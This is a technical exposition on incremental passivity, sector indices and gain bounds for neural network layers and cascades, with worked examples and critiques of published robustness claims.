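In *The Singular Angle of Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove this for whole systems, comparing each input with zero. They also show that the angle of a cascade is at most the sum of its components' angles.

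For the matrix above, δν = 0.09, so the cosine is at least 0.6 and the angle is at most 53.1°. The input change (2, −1) reaches this limit. The matrix maps it to (1.5, 0.75). The inner product of the two vectors is 2.25 and the product of their lengths is 3.75, so the cosine is 0.6.

A cosine cannot exceed 1, so two positive indices must satisfy δν ≤ 1/4. At δν = 1/4 the ball shrinks to a point and Δy must equal Δu/(2δ), so the map is a fixed multiple of the input plus a constant. Above 1/4, no map defined on two or more input points satisfies the condition. If both indices are negative, every map satisfies the condition when δν ≥ 1/4. With δ = ν = −1/2, for example, the condition reduces to |Δu + Δy|² ≥ 0, which always holds.

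The product δν does not depend on the units of the output, because multiplying the output by k > 0 changes δ to δ/k and ν to kν. The angle limit therefore stays the same too, while both sector slopes are multiplied by k. So δν describes how far the map can turn an input change from its original direction, and the ratio ν/δ, which equals ab, sets the scale of the gain.

The table compares the bounds for four pairs, where the square-root bound is the one with |ν| and the plus sign.

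| δ | ν | Sector slopes | Exact gain bound | 1/δ | Square-root bound | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 90° |
| 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.25 and 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.716 | 53.1° |
| 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.530 and 0.594 | 0.594 | 1.124 | 1.375 | 3.2° |
| 1 | −2 | −1 and 2 | 2 | 1 (not valid) | 2.236 | 180° |

One of the networks that Rahnama and colleagues trained has δ = 0.89 and ν = 0.28, so δν = 0.2492, just below the limit of 0.25. The square-root bound on its gain is 1.375, which allows perturbations to grow by 37.5%, but a map with these indices must shrink every perturbation by at least 40%. With the correct minus sign, the bound would be 0.796.

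The small angle shows how restrictive these values are. Since c = 0.562 and r = 0.032, Δy can differ from 0.562Δu by at most 3.2% of the length of Δu. The map therefore shrinks its input almost uniformly and keeps the relative distances between inputs nearly unchanged. A classifier has to bring different pictures of the same object together, so index values this close to the limit do not indicate a usefully robust classifier.

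### A picture of gain and angle

The scaled relative graph, which Ryu and colleagues introduced to prove that optimisation algorithms converge, shows gain and angle in one picture. Each pair of different inputs gives a point at distance |Δy|/|Δu| from the origin and at angle θ to the positive horizontal axis. The graph also includes the point's mirror image below the axis, because the angle between two vectors has no sign. Both points have horizontal coordinate Δu·Δy/|Δu|².

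Each property then corresponds to a region that must contain the whole graph:

| Property | Region |
|---|---|
| Incremental gain at most γ | Disc of radius γ around the origin |
| Incremental passivity | Right half of the plane, including the vertical axis |
| Input index ν, with δ = 0 | Everything on or to the right of the vertical line through ν |
| Output index δ > 0, with ν = 0 | Disc whose diameter runs from 0 to 1/δ on the horizontal axis |
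| Both indices, with δ > 0 | Disc whose diameter runs from a to b on the horizontal axis |

The graph of y = −u is the single point −1, which is in the disc of radius 1 but in the left half of the plane. The graph of y = u³ is the positive horizontal axis, which is in the right half, but no disc contains it. The graph of the 90° rotation is two points on the vertical axis, one unit above and one unit below the origin.

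For the matrix with slopes 0.25 and 2.25, the graph is the circle through those two points, with centre 1.25 and radius 1. The point farthest from the origin gives the gain of 2.25. The tangent from the origin gives the largest angle, whose sine is the radius divided by the distance to the centre, 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the angle is again 53.1°. The angle limit disappears when ν is negative because the origin is then inside the circle, which has points in every direction from it.

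Ryu and colleagues also show that no point can be removed from these regions. For any point in the plane, a map that rotates two-dimensional vectors by the point's angle and scales them by its distance from the origin has a graph consisting of only that point and its mirror image. If the point is in the region, the map has the property. The limits on gain and angle therefore cannot be tightened without knowing more about the map than its two indices.

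One can also infer a property from the graph if the property is an inequality involving only |Δu|², |Δy|² and Δu·Δy, and scaling all three by the same factor does not affect it. Every property in the table meets these conditions, but being the gradient of a convex function does not. For example, the graph of the 90° rotation lies entirely inside the region for such gradients, even though the rotation is not the gradient of a convex function.

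A function of one number has its graph on the horizontal axis, because Δy points either the same way as Δu or the opposite way. Applying the function separately to each entry of a vector can change the angle between Δu and Δy, since it may shrink one entry of Δu and keep another. *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* studies the corresponding case for signals, where a function acts at each moment, and finds that the ReLU and a saturation have the same graph, the disc whose diameter runs from 0 to 1. A saturation follows its input up to a limit and then stays constant.

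The distance between two such graphs can bound the incremental gain of a feedback loop. *Scaled Relative Graph Separation for Unbounded Nonlinear Systems* (2026) is recent work in this area.

### Where the Lipschitz condition fits in

Aquino and colleagues describe the Lipschitz condition as a special case of their framework, in which the slopes of the sector can be chosen independently. This is true of the general supply rate they start with, which weights |Δy|², Δu·Δy and |Δu|² separately. Setting the weight of the inner product to zero leaves |Δy| ≤ γ|Δu|. But their sector condition is the two-index form, in which the inner product always has weight 1, so this term cannot be removed.

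In that form, the Lipschitz condition is a limiting case. Its sector has slopes −γ and γ, which sum to zero, so δ = 1/(a + b) would have to be infinite. In the picture, the disc for two indices is centred at 1/(2δ), which is always to the right of the origin, where the Lipschitz disc is centred.

With finite indices, a condition that admits every map with gain γ also admits some maps with larger gain. It must admit y = −γu, which requires ν ≤ −γ − δγ², so the upper slope is at least γ + 1/δ. For γ = 1, choosing δ = 10 and ν = −11 gives slopes of −1 and 1.1, and choosing δ = 100 and ν = −101 gives −1 and 1.01. Increasing δ can make the excess over γ as small as one likes, but it remains positive for every finite δ.

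Being free to choose the lower slope also does not improve a guarantee that uses only the length of Δy, because the upper slope alone limits that length. The lower slope does add information about direction. Any two-index condition with δ > 0 and δν < 1/4 holds exactly when y − cu, the output minus a fixed multiple of the input, has an incremental gain of at most r, which is a Lipschitz condition on y − cu instead of y.

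### Turning passivity into a gain of at most 1

This subtraction does not work for plain passivity, where δ = 0 and no finite c exists. Instead, one can change both the input and the output, using p = u + y as the new input and q = u − y as the new output. Expanding the squares gives

|Δp|² − |Δq|² = 4Δu·Δy.

The right side is non-negative for every pair exactly when |Δq| ≤ |Δp| for every pair. If the original map is incrementally passive, the map from p to q therefore has an incremental gain of at most 1. This map is well defined because two inputs with the same p also have the same q, and are therefore equal, since u = (p + q)/2. As Sepulchre and colleagues note, the change of variables comes from electrical circuit theory, where engineers call it the scattering transform. Many authors divide p and q by √2, which does not affect the gain.

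For y = ku, the new map is q = (1 − k)/(1 + k)·p. As k rises from 0 towards infinity, the factor falls from 1 towards −1, so the new map has a gain below 1 for any positive k, however large. The map y = −0.5u, which is not passive, becomes q = 3p. For the ReLU, negative inputs give p = q = u, and positive inputs give p = 2u and q = 0, so the new map is q = min(p, 0). The function y = u³, which has no finite gain, becomes a map whose slope, (1 − 3u²)/(1 + 3u²), lies between −1 and 1.

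The gain of at most 1 belongs to the map from p to q, so the transform does not show that the passive map itself is insensitive to perturbations. The transform is useful because it lets methods for limiting gain also produce passive models. van Waarde and Sepulchre (2021), in *Kernel-based models for system analysis*, use it to learn models from recorded inputs and outputs. They first fit a map with a gain of at most 1, which is a standard regularised least-squares problem, and then change the variables back to obtain an incrementally passive model.

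Van Waarde and Sepulchre apply the method to the potassium current in a nerve cell. The experimental data for this current are consistent with incremental passivity, but they prove that the classic Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which physiologists fitted to such data, are not incrementally passive. Their method also works for other quadratic supply rates, provided that the supply rate's matrix has the right numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. For the two-index condition, this requirement is δν < 1/4.

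## Which network layers can be incrementally passive

Every weight matrix has a finite gain, but very few make an incrementally passive layer. Incremental passivity is defined using the inner product Δu·Δy, which requires equal numbers of inputs and outputs, and classifiers usually have far more inputs than outputs. For example, a network for MNIST takes 784 pixel values and returns 10 scores, so Δu·Δy is undefined. The simplest fix is to append 774 zeros to the scores, which leaves the Euclidean norm of Δy unchanged.

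### More inputs than outputs

Even with the added zeros, ν cannot be positive. A positive ν would mean that different images always have different scores, but by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, no continuous map from 784 dimensions to 10 is one-to-one.

For many networks, the first layer alone gives a simpler proof that ν cannot be positive. The MNIST network of Rahnama and colleagues has 784 inputs and 50 units in its first layer, so the weight matrix maps at least 734 independent input directions to zero. Moving an image along one of these directions doesn't change the output of any layer, so ν cannot be positive for the first layer or the whole network. Rahnama and colleagues chose ν = 0.29 for this layer and ν = 0.28 for the whole network as design parameters before training, but no weights can achieve these values.

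Requiring only ν = 0 does not help much. Suppose the score for some digit depends on a pixel that the padding pairs with a zero. If the pixel paired with that score increases slightly, and the other pixel changes enough to lower the score, the inner product is negative, because its only nonzero term is a positive input change times a negative output change. The padded network is therefore incrementally passive only if its scores ignore all 774 pixels paired with zeros.

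The general supply rate of Aquino and colleagues allows a rectangular matrix between Δu and Δy, so it could avoid padding. But their theorem about whole networks uses the ordinary inner product, and they also test on MNIST.

### Square ReLU layers

Having equal numbers of inputs and outputs solves the dimension problem, but a ReLU layer that mixes its inputs is still not incrementally passive. Let y = max(Wu + b, 0) with a square matrix W, and suppose that for each unit there is some input at which only that unit is active. The layer is then incrementally passive exactly when W is diagonal and has no negative entries.

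To prove this, start from an input where only unit i is active. A small enough Δu leaves all the other outputs at zero, so

Δu·Δy = Δuᵢ(wᵢ₁Δu₁ + … + wᵢₙΔuₙ).

If some off-diagonal weight wᵢⱼ is not zero, changing only input entries i and j, by Δuᵢ = t and Δuⱼ = −t(wᵢᵢ + 1)/wᵢⱼ, makes the bracket −t and the inner product −t², so the layer is not passive. All off-diagonal weights must therefore be zero. The inner product then reduces to wᵢᵢ(Δuᵢ)², so passivity also requires wᵢᵢ ≥ 0. Conversely, if W is diagonal with no negative entries, each output is a non-decreasing function of its own input, and the layer is passive.

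The condition on the units holds for every invertible W, because Wu + b can then take any value. It can fail for other matrices. If W is a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are all 1 and the biases are equal, the two units always switch together. Both outputs then change by the same amount, with the same sign as Δu₁ + Δu₂, so the layer is passive although W is not diagonal. If the biases are unequal, the layer is not passive, because one unit is active alone for some inputs.

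Adding a ReLU can stop a layer from being incrementally passive. Without a ReLU, the layer whose weight matrix has rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1.25) has δ = 0.4 and ν = 0.225. With a ReLU and zero bias, moving the input from (1, −1) to (1.1, −1.2) changes the output from (0.25, 0) to (0.175, 0). The inner product of the input and output changes is 0.1 × (−0.075) = −0.0075, which is negative, whereas incremental passivity requires it to be nonnegative.

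The matrix of a convolution is diagonal only if the filter multiplies each entry by a constant. A convolutional ReLU layer that combines neighbouring pixels, for example to detect an edge, is therefore not passive if its matrix is square and invertible.

### Is leaky ReLU more robust?

The slope of a leaky ReLU lies between a and 1. With these as sector slopes, the formulas for the indices give

δ = 1/(1 + a) and ν = a/(1 + a).

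An ordinary ReLU has δ = 1 and ν = 0. As the slope a for negative inputs rises from 0 to 1, δ falls to 1/2 and ν rises to 1/2, while the gain stays at 1.

For the same weights and the same two inputs, each output entry of a single layer changes at least as much with leaky ReLU as with ReLU. Where ReLU removes a perturbation completely, leaky ReLU passes on a fraction *a* of it. Rahnama and colleagues nevertheless take their theory to suggest that leaky ReLU is more robust, and they cite experiments by others that suggest the same. But their limit on the weights does not depend on *a*, and they note that it also holds for ordinary ReLU.

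Aquino and colleagues suggest that leaky ReLU may be more robust than ReLU because their limit on the spectral norm of W is larger for leaky ReLU. Meeting this limit is sufficient for a layer to have chosen indices, but a sufficient condition that is easier to meet does not make the layer less sensitive. The limit is also not always larger for leaky ReLU. The slope a of leaky ReLU raises the limit through a term proportional to the square of the smallest factor by which W stretches a vector, but it also divides the limit by 1 + a. If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the smallest factor is zero, so the limit is smaller for leaky ReLU than for ReLU.

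Leaky ReLU does help with passivity. Take the layer with rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1.25) again, at an input where only the first unit is active. A small change v = (v₁, v₂) gives the inner product

1.25v₁² + (1 + a)v₁v₂ + 1.25a·v₂².

With leaky ReLU, whose slope for negative inputs is a, the layer is incrementally passive exactly when (1 + a)² ≤ 6.25a, which for slopes below 1 means a ≥ 0.25. It is not passive at the common choice a = 0.01. Its incremental gain is 2.25 in both cases. Any advantage of leaky ReLU in experiments would have to come from the weights that training finds or from the way later layers combine the changes in this layer's output.

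### How inputs and outputs are paired

The map y = u is incrementally passive. Swapping its two outputs gives y = (u₂, u₁), which is not incrementally passive, because the input change (1, −1) produces the output change (−1, 1) and their inner product is −2. Swapping entries does not change the length of Δy, so both maps have an incremental gain of 1.

Renumbering a classifier's classes is a swap of this kind. The task doesn't determine which pixel is paired with the score for "7", but changing the pairing can make a passive network non-passive or the reverse, even though every picture still gets the same label.

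Any square linear layer can be made passive, without changing its gain, by rotating or reflecting its outputs. This is because for any square matrix W there is an orthogonal matrix, one that preserves all lengths, whose product with W is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

Passivity is more meaningful where the problem itself pairs each input with an output. A denoiser returns a corrected value for each pixel, an electrical port has one voltage and one current, and the gradient of a function has one entry for each input. Most networks that are passive by construction have been developed for problems like these.

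### Using the same weights twice

One such design multiplies by W, applies the activation and then multiplies by the transpose of W, which has W's rows as its columns:

y = Wᵀσ(Wu + a) + b.

In the layer Wᵀσ(Wu + a) + b, a and b are bias vectors. Chaudhari, Pranav and Moura (2024) prove in *Gradient Networks* that this layer is the gradient of a convex function, and hence incrementally passive, whenever σ is also the gradient of a convex function. Any continuous, non-decreasing activation applied entry by entry meets this condition. For ReLU, the layer is the gradient of b·u plus the sum of ½max(zᵢ, 0)² over the entries zᵢ of Wu + a.

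The passivity also follows directly. If Δs is the change in the activation's output, then

Δu·Δy = Δu·WᵀΔs = (WΔu)·Δs ≥ 0,

because each entry of Δs has the same sign as the corresponding entry of WΔu, or is zero. The second matrix returns the change to the coordinates of the input, so W can mix entries freely and need not be square.

This design also limits the gain when the activation's slopes are between 0 and 1. Then (WΔu)·Δs ≥ |Δs|² and |Δy| ≤ ‖W‖·|Δs|, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, so δ = 1/‖W‖² and the gain is at most ‖W‖². For the matrix with spectral norm 2.25, the limit is about 5.06.

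The design cannot represent the gradient of every convex function if its activations act on each entry separately. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore also use activations that act on a group of entries, such as the softmax, and prove that these networks can approximate the gradient of any differentiable convex function. They tested their gradient networks, without adversarial perturbations, on gradient fields and on the motion of two bodies under their mutual attraction. Mean squared error was up to 15 decibels lower than with existing methods on the first task and up to 11 decibels lower on the second, or about 32 and 13 times smaller.

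Another route is to build a convex function with one output and differentiate it. In *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) study the usual construction, which forbids negative weights after the first layer. It covers every convex function that a ReLU network of the same size can represent when there is one hidden layer, but they give a four-unit example showing that this fails with two. They also give an exact test for convexity in small networks, which compares the gradients on either side of each boundary between linear regions.

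The gradient of a convex ReLU network is incrementally passive but usually has no finite gain, because it jumps at the boundaries between the network's linear regions. For example, the gradient of max(u, 0) jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0. A smooth activation with bounded slopes avoids these jumps.

Modelling the gradient directly can also fit data better. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) reports that a monotone network was more accurate than a differentiated convex network, and about twice as fast, in a materials-modelling example with a stepwise gradient.

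Passive maps need not be gradients. For example, adding a 90° rotation to a passive map does not change the inner product in the passivity condition, so the sum is still passive. *Learning truly monotone operators with applications to nonlinear inverse problems* (2024) covers this larger class and characterises passivity using matrix eigenvalues that can be estimated during training.

### Skip connections

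A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, y = u + F(u), as in the residual networks (ResNets) common in image classification. If F has a gain of L below 1, then

Δu·Δy = |Δu|² + Δu·ΔF ≥ (1 − L)|Δu|².

The block therefore has ν of at least 1 − L when δ = 0. Δy differs from Δu by at most L|Δu|, so the sector slopes are 1 − L and 1 + L, which correspond to δ = 1/2 and ν = (1 − L²)/2. When L = 0.5, the block multiplies the length of an input change by 0.5 to 1.5 and turns it by at most 30°.

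Rahnama and colleagues reach the opposite verdict, that skip connections make a network less robust. They begin with indices δ and ν for the whole block and rewrite the condition in terms of F. For δ < 1/2, their algebra shows that F must have the indices

δ/(1 − 2δ) and (ν + δ − 1)/(1 − 2δ).

They then swap the two pairs of indices, treating δ and ν as those of F and the new expressions as those of the whole block. They therefore require ν + δ > 1 of F and conclude that a block with a skip needs stricter limits on its weights. When the indices are assigned correctly, ν + δ > 1 only requires F to have a positive input index, and the block can be passive without this.

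A skip connection adds exactly 1 to both sector slopes. If F has slopes −0.5 and 0.5, it may not be passive, but the block has slopes 0.5 and 1.5, so it is passive with δ = 0.5 and ν = 0.375. The skip connection raises the input index and also raises the upper limit on the gain from 0.5 to 1.5.

What happens to the actual gain depends on F. For F(u) = 0.5u it rises from 0.5 to 1.5, for F(u) = −0.5u it stays at 0.5, and for F(u) = −0.9u it falls from 0.9 to 0.1. A skip can even help to keep the gain at or below 1. Let G(u) = Wᵀσ(Wu + a), with activation slopes between 0 and 1, and consider y = u − hG(u) for a positive number h. Because G has output index 1/‖W‖²,

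|Δy|² = |Δu|² − 2hΔu·ΔG + h²|ΔG|² ≤ |Δu|² − h(2/‖W‖² − h)|ΔG|²,

so the gain is at most 1 if h ≤ 2/‖W‖².

Rahnama and colleagues are right that a perturbation can travel along the skip connection. If L is below 1, every perturbation keeps at least a fraction 1 − L of its length, so the block cannot eliminate it. But an ordinary ResNet does not constrain L to be below 1, and its blocks are not guaranteed to be passive or insensitive to perturbations. Their ImageNet experiment compares several ways of training a ResNet50, so it does not isolate the effect of the skip connections.

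### Equilibrium networks

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, use passivity inside a network to make sure that its output exists. An equilibrium network replaces a stack of layers with a single equation for its hidden state z,

z = σ(Wz + Uu + b).

In general this equation can have no solution or several. Winston and Kolter require that the map from z to z − Wz have a positive input index m, which guarantees exactly one. They achieve this by writing

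W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and training can choose A and B freely. The inner product of z and z − Wz is then m|z|² + |Az|², since B − Bᵀ contributes nothing.

Repeated substitution may not find the solution, even when there is only one. With a single ReLU unit, W = −3 and Uu + b = 1, the only solution is z = 1/4. Repeatedly replacing z with max(−3z + 1, 0), starting from zero, alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Replacing z with max(¾z + ¼(−3z + 1), 0) instead reaches 1/4 in one step. Winston and Kolter use more general methods of this type, with proofs that they converge.

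Their condition concerns the hidden state and does not make the map from image to output passive, because it leaves U unrestricted. It does have consequences for perturbations. Let p = Uu + b be the input that the equation receives. For activation slopes between 0 and 1, Δz·(WΔz + Δp) ≥ |Δz|², and therefore

Δz·Δp ≥ Δz·(Δz − WΔz) ≥ m|Δz|².

So the map from p to z is incrementally passive with output index m, even though W mixes the units. The gain from u to z is at most ‖U‖/m. A small m can guarantee a unique solution while allowing a very large gain.

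Winston and Kolter tested accuracy and training stability on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a network with 172,000 parameters reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for an augmented neural ODE of the same size, which also guarantees a unique solution. A larger version reached 89.0% with augmented training data. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, their best small network reached 92.4%, compared with 83.5% for the augmented neural ODE. Without the specialised solution methods, equilibrium networks of the same structure diverged early in training, even when they used the same formula for W.

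*Lipschitz Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (2020) uses an inner product that weights the coordinates differently, which admits more networks. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) examines networks whose weights have been rounded to save memory. If rounding changes W by a matrix with spectral norm below the margin m, the input index stays positive and the equation keeps its unique solution.

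### Passive layers with limits on both sides

Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, build layers with a chosen input index μ and a chosen limit γ on the gain (which they write as ν). Each layer is y = μu + H(u), where H is a small network whose hidden layers all connect directly to the input and the output. With one hidden layer, H can be Vᵀσ(Vu + a), which satisfies both limits if ‖V‖² ≤ γ − μ. For several hidden layers, they derive a matrix inequality and a formula that turns any free parameters into weights that satisfy it, so ordinary training methods can adjust the parameters without breaking the guarantee. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes the same strategy for layers that only need a gain of at most 1.

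The matrix inequality implies more than the two limits. It gives H an output index of 1/(γ − μ), so the whole layer has sector slopes μ and γ and satisfies the two-index condition. For μ = 1 and γ = 4, the two limits alone allow an angle of up to 75.5° between Δu and Δy, but the two-index condition allows only up to 36.9°.

Their full network, BiLipNet, alternates these layers with orthogonal ones. The whole network is generally not passive, but it is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that |Δy|/|Δu| has a positive lower limit as well as an upper one. Each limit is the product of the layers' corresponding limits. The lower limit makes the network invertible and keeps the outputs for different inputs apart, which is useful for recognising inputs unlike the training data.

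Wang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers that estimate their own uncertainty. They replaced the residual parts of an existing design with BiLipNets that had the same limits. At the tightest setting, accuracy rose from 62.7% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.3% to 72.6% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It rose from 26.5% to 54.4% on CIFAR-100, although the confidence estimates became less accurate. The comparison network lacked its usual batch normalisation, a rescaling step that would have invalidated its limits. The tests did not include adversarial attacks.

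They also used BiLipNets to learn functions that are easy to minimise. If G is a BiLipNet, ½|G(u)|² has a single minimum, which can be found by inverting G. They fitted such a function to 10,000 samples of a standard 20-dimensional test function whose lowest value is zero. At the fitted function's minimum, the test function's value was 0.041, compared with 0.475 at the best sample.

*Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) extended the layers to recurrent models. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2026) develop the theory and add tests in a longer paper with the same main title. Their condition, "strong input-output monotonicity", is the two-index condition with both sides doubled and both indices positive.

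One of their tests includes adversarial perturbations. The models predict the position of the last of four carts connected by springs from the force on the first. The table gives the relative prediction error without an attack and with one that can change the input by up to 0.05 at each step. The lower limit on |Δy|/|Δu| is 0.1 for all the BiLipRENs.

| Model | Limit on the gain | Error without attack | Error under attack | Increase |
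|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLipREN | 4 | 0.281 | 0.362 | 0.081 |
| BiLipREN | 8 | 0.216 | 0.321 | 0.105 |
| BiLipREN | 32 | 0.181 | 0.298 | 0.117 |
| Recurrent model without these limits | None set | 0.152 | 0.373 | 0.221 |

A tighter limit on the gain reduces the damage from the attack but also makes the model less accurate before the attack. Among the BiLipRENs, the one with the loosest limit has the smallest error under attack.

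Zhang and colleagues also apply their models to controlling water tanks and planning paths around obstacles. Other recent papers also use BiLipNet in robotics and control. *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability* (2026) plans robot motions with it, and the ratio of the two limits determines how far a path can deviate from a straight line. *LOInK* (2026) uses it to find joint positions that put a robot in a desired pose. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds an energy-like function, ½|G(x) − G(0)|², to show that a controller brings a system's state x to rest at zero. The lower limit on G ensures that this function is zero only at x = 0.

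## What happens when layers are composed

A network is a cascade in which each layer's output is the next layer's input. Let Δ₀ be the change in the input of an n-layer network and Δᵢ the resulting change in the output of layer i. A bound on every layer's gain always gives a bound on the network's gain, but a cascade of passive layers may not be passive.

### Gains multiply

If layer i has gain γᵢ, then |Δᵢ| ≤ γᵢ|Δᵢ₋₁|. Applying this to one layer after another gives

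|Δₙ| ≤ γ₁γ₂…γₙ|Δ₀|.

For activations with slopes between −1 and 1, γᵢ is at most the spectral norm of the weight matrix Wᵢ, so the product of the spectral norms bounds the gain of the whole network. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this as arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because it is easy to compute. Power iteration, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and then by its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that W stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux do this for convolutions without writing out the matrix, by differentiating ½|f(u) − f(0)|², whose gradient is WᵀWu. The estimates approach the spectral norm from below, so a certificate needs enough iterations or a small safety margin.

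The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the true gain, because successive layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But together they return the input unchanged, so the true gain is 1. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million and the true gain is still 1.

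The activation matters too. Suppose the first layer turns a number u into the pair (u, u − 1), and the second layer subtracts the second entry from the first. Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms is 2.

| Activation between the layers | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU | max(u, 0) − max(u − 1, 0) | 1 |
| Absolute value | \|u\| − \|u − 1\| | 2 |

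The product is exact for the absolute value, whose slopes are −1 and 1. It has to cover that case because its only assumption about the activation is that it cannot make a change larger. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* points out that the product does not use the fact that a ReLU's slopes lie between 0 and 1. Tighter bounds for whole networks use this fact. The table also shows that a ReLU can make a cascade more sensitive than it would be without an activation, by blocking one of two changes that would otherwise cancel.

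Scaman and Virmaux show that the product of the layers' gains equals the network's true gain only if the activations map the direction in which each layer's output changes most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. They estimate the gap in an idealised case, where these directions are random, the layers are very wide, and each matrix stretches one direction much more than all others. Each activation layer then makes the product too large by a further factor of about π, so with five weight matrices and four activation layers between them, the product is about 100 times the true gain.

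This is close to the best case for improving on the product. If the second-largest singular value of every matrix is a tenth of the largest, their theorem guarantees a reduction to about 54% per activation layer instead of 32%. If the second-largest is more than about 41% of the largest, the theorem guarantees no reduction. Luo and colleagues note that the directions in a real network are also not independent from layer to layer.

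### Passive layers can form a network that is not passive

A 60° rotation turns an input difference Δu into an output difference Δy of the same length, with Δu·Δy = |Δu|²·cos 60° = 0.5|Δu|². The rotation is therefore incrementally passive with δ = ν = 0.25. Applying it twice gives a 120° rotation, for which Δu·Δy = −0.5|Δu|², so the cascade is not incrementally passive. The product of the two gains is 1, which is exactly the cascade's gain. ReLU layers can perform these rotations on any bounded set of inputs if their biases are large enough to keep every unit active.

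Layers other than rotations also have this problem. The matrix with rows (1.25, 1) and (1, 1.25) and the diagonal matrix with entries 0.25 and 2.25 are both gradients of convex functions, with δ = 0.4 and ν = 0.225. Applying the first and then the second to the input change (2, −1) gives (1.5, 0.75) and then (0.375, 1.6875). The inner product of the input and output changes is −0.9375, so stacking the passive gradient layers of the previous section can produce a network that is not passive.

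Composing static functions of a single number preserves incremental passivity, because a non-decreasing function of a non-decreasing function is non-decreasing. Systems with memory can lose passivity when connected in series, even if their inputs and outputs are single numbers at each moment. MathWorks' *Series Interconnection of Passive Systems* gives an example of two passive linear systems whose series connection is not passive, with an input index of about −1.29.

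### Layer angles add up

Each passive layer may turn a change by up to 90°, and these turns can add up. If layer i turns every change by at most θᵢ, the cascade turns every change by at most θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ. When the changes are scaled to length 1, they become points on a sphere, and the angle between two of them is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. The shortest path from the input change Δ₀ to the output change Δₙ cannot be longer than the path through all the points in between. This is the incremental form of the rule that Chen and colleagues prove for whole systems.

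A cascade is therefore passive if its layers' angles sum to at most 90°. For n layers with the same positive indices, each may turn a change by at most 90°/n. Since indices δ and ν limit the angle to arccos(2√(δν)), this requires

δν ≥ cos²(90°/n)/4.

No smaller product is sufficient. If δν is slightly below this limit, a rotation by slightly more than 90°/n, scaled by a suitable constant, has indices δ and ν. Composing n copies of this map gives a map that is not passive.

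As n grows, this limit approaches 0.25, the largest possible value of δν. The last column of the table gives the largest distance between Δy and the nearest fixed multiple cΔu, as a share of the length of cΔu.

| Layers | Largest angle per layer | Smallest δν | Largest deviation from cΔu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45° | 0.125 | 71% |
| 3 | 30° | 0.1875 | 50% |
| 5 | 18° | 0.226 | 31% |
| 10 | 9° | 0.244 | 16% |
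| 50 | 1.8° | 0.2498 | 3.1% |

A deep network certified in this way must consist of layers that do little more than rescale their input. In a certified two-layer cascade, the most amplified change can be amplified at most 34 times as much as the least amplified one. This limit falls to 27 for three layers and approaches about 23 for very deep cascades. It is a severe restriction for a classifier, which usually needs to suppress some changes almost completely and respond strongly to others.

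The rule works best for residual blocks because they are close to the identity. A block y = u + F(u), where F has a gain of L below 1, rotates a change in its input by at most arcsin L. Three blocks with L = 0.5 are therefore guaranteed to form a passive cascade, but ten blocks need L ≤ 0.156 for the same guarantee.

### The cascade matrix test

The angle rule does not give indices for the network. Yu and Antsaklis (2010), in *A Passivity Measure Of Systems In Cascade Based On Passivity Indices*, proposed a test that does. Each layer satisfies

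Δᵢ₋₁·Δᵢ − δᵢ|Δᵢ|² − νᵢ|Δᵢ₋₁|² ≥ 0,

so the sum of these supply rates over all layers is also non-negative. The network has indices δ and ν if

Δ₀·Δₙ − δ|Δₙ|² − ν|Δ₀|² ≥ 0.

This is certain to hold if the left side is at least as large as the sum for every choice of Δ₀, …, Δₙ. The difference between the two is a quadratic function of these changes, so the requirement is that its matrix have no negative eigenvalues. For two layers the matrix has the rows

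(ν₁ − ν, −½, ½), (−½, δ₁ + ν₂, −½), (½, −½, δ₂ − δ).

For more layers, the matrix has diagonal entries ν₁ − ν, then the sums δᵢ + νᵢ₊₁, and finally δₙ − δ. The entries next to the diagonal are −½, the top-right and bottom-left entries are ½, and all others are zero. Yu and Antsaklis write the matrix with the opposite signs.

A matrix with no negative eigenvalues keeps this property when all but two of its rows and the matching columns are removed. Keeping only the first and last leaves the rows (ν₁ − ν, ½) and (½, δₙ − δ). Both diagonal entries must be positive, and the determinant must not be negative, so

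(ν₁ − ν)(δₙ − δ) ≥ 1/4.

This corner condition takes one multiplication to check, and published layer indices that fail it cannot pass the test. To certify that the network is passive, with δ = ν = 0, ν₁δₙ must be at least 1/4. If all the layers have the same indices, ν₁δₙ equals the product of a single layer's two indices, which is at most 1/4, so only layers that are exact multiples of the identity can meet the condition.

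For the two 60° rotations, the matrix has the rows

(0.25 − ν, −½, ½), (−½, ½, −½), (½, −½, 0.25 − δ).

With ν = δ = 0, the corner product is 0.0625, so the test correctly does not certify passivity. At (1, 1, 0), the quadratic function equals −0.25 − ν, so ν can be at most −0.25. The point (0, 1, 1) gives the same limit for δ. With both at −0.25, the function becomes ½|Δ₀ − Δ₁ + Δ₂|², which is never negative, so the test certifies these values. They are exact because a 120° rotation satisfies the resulting condition with equality.

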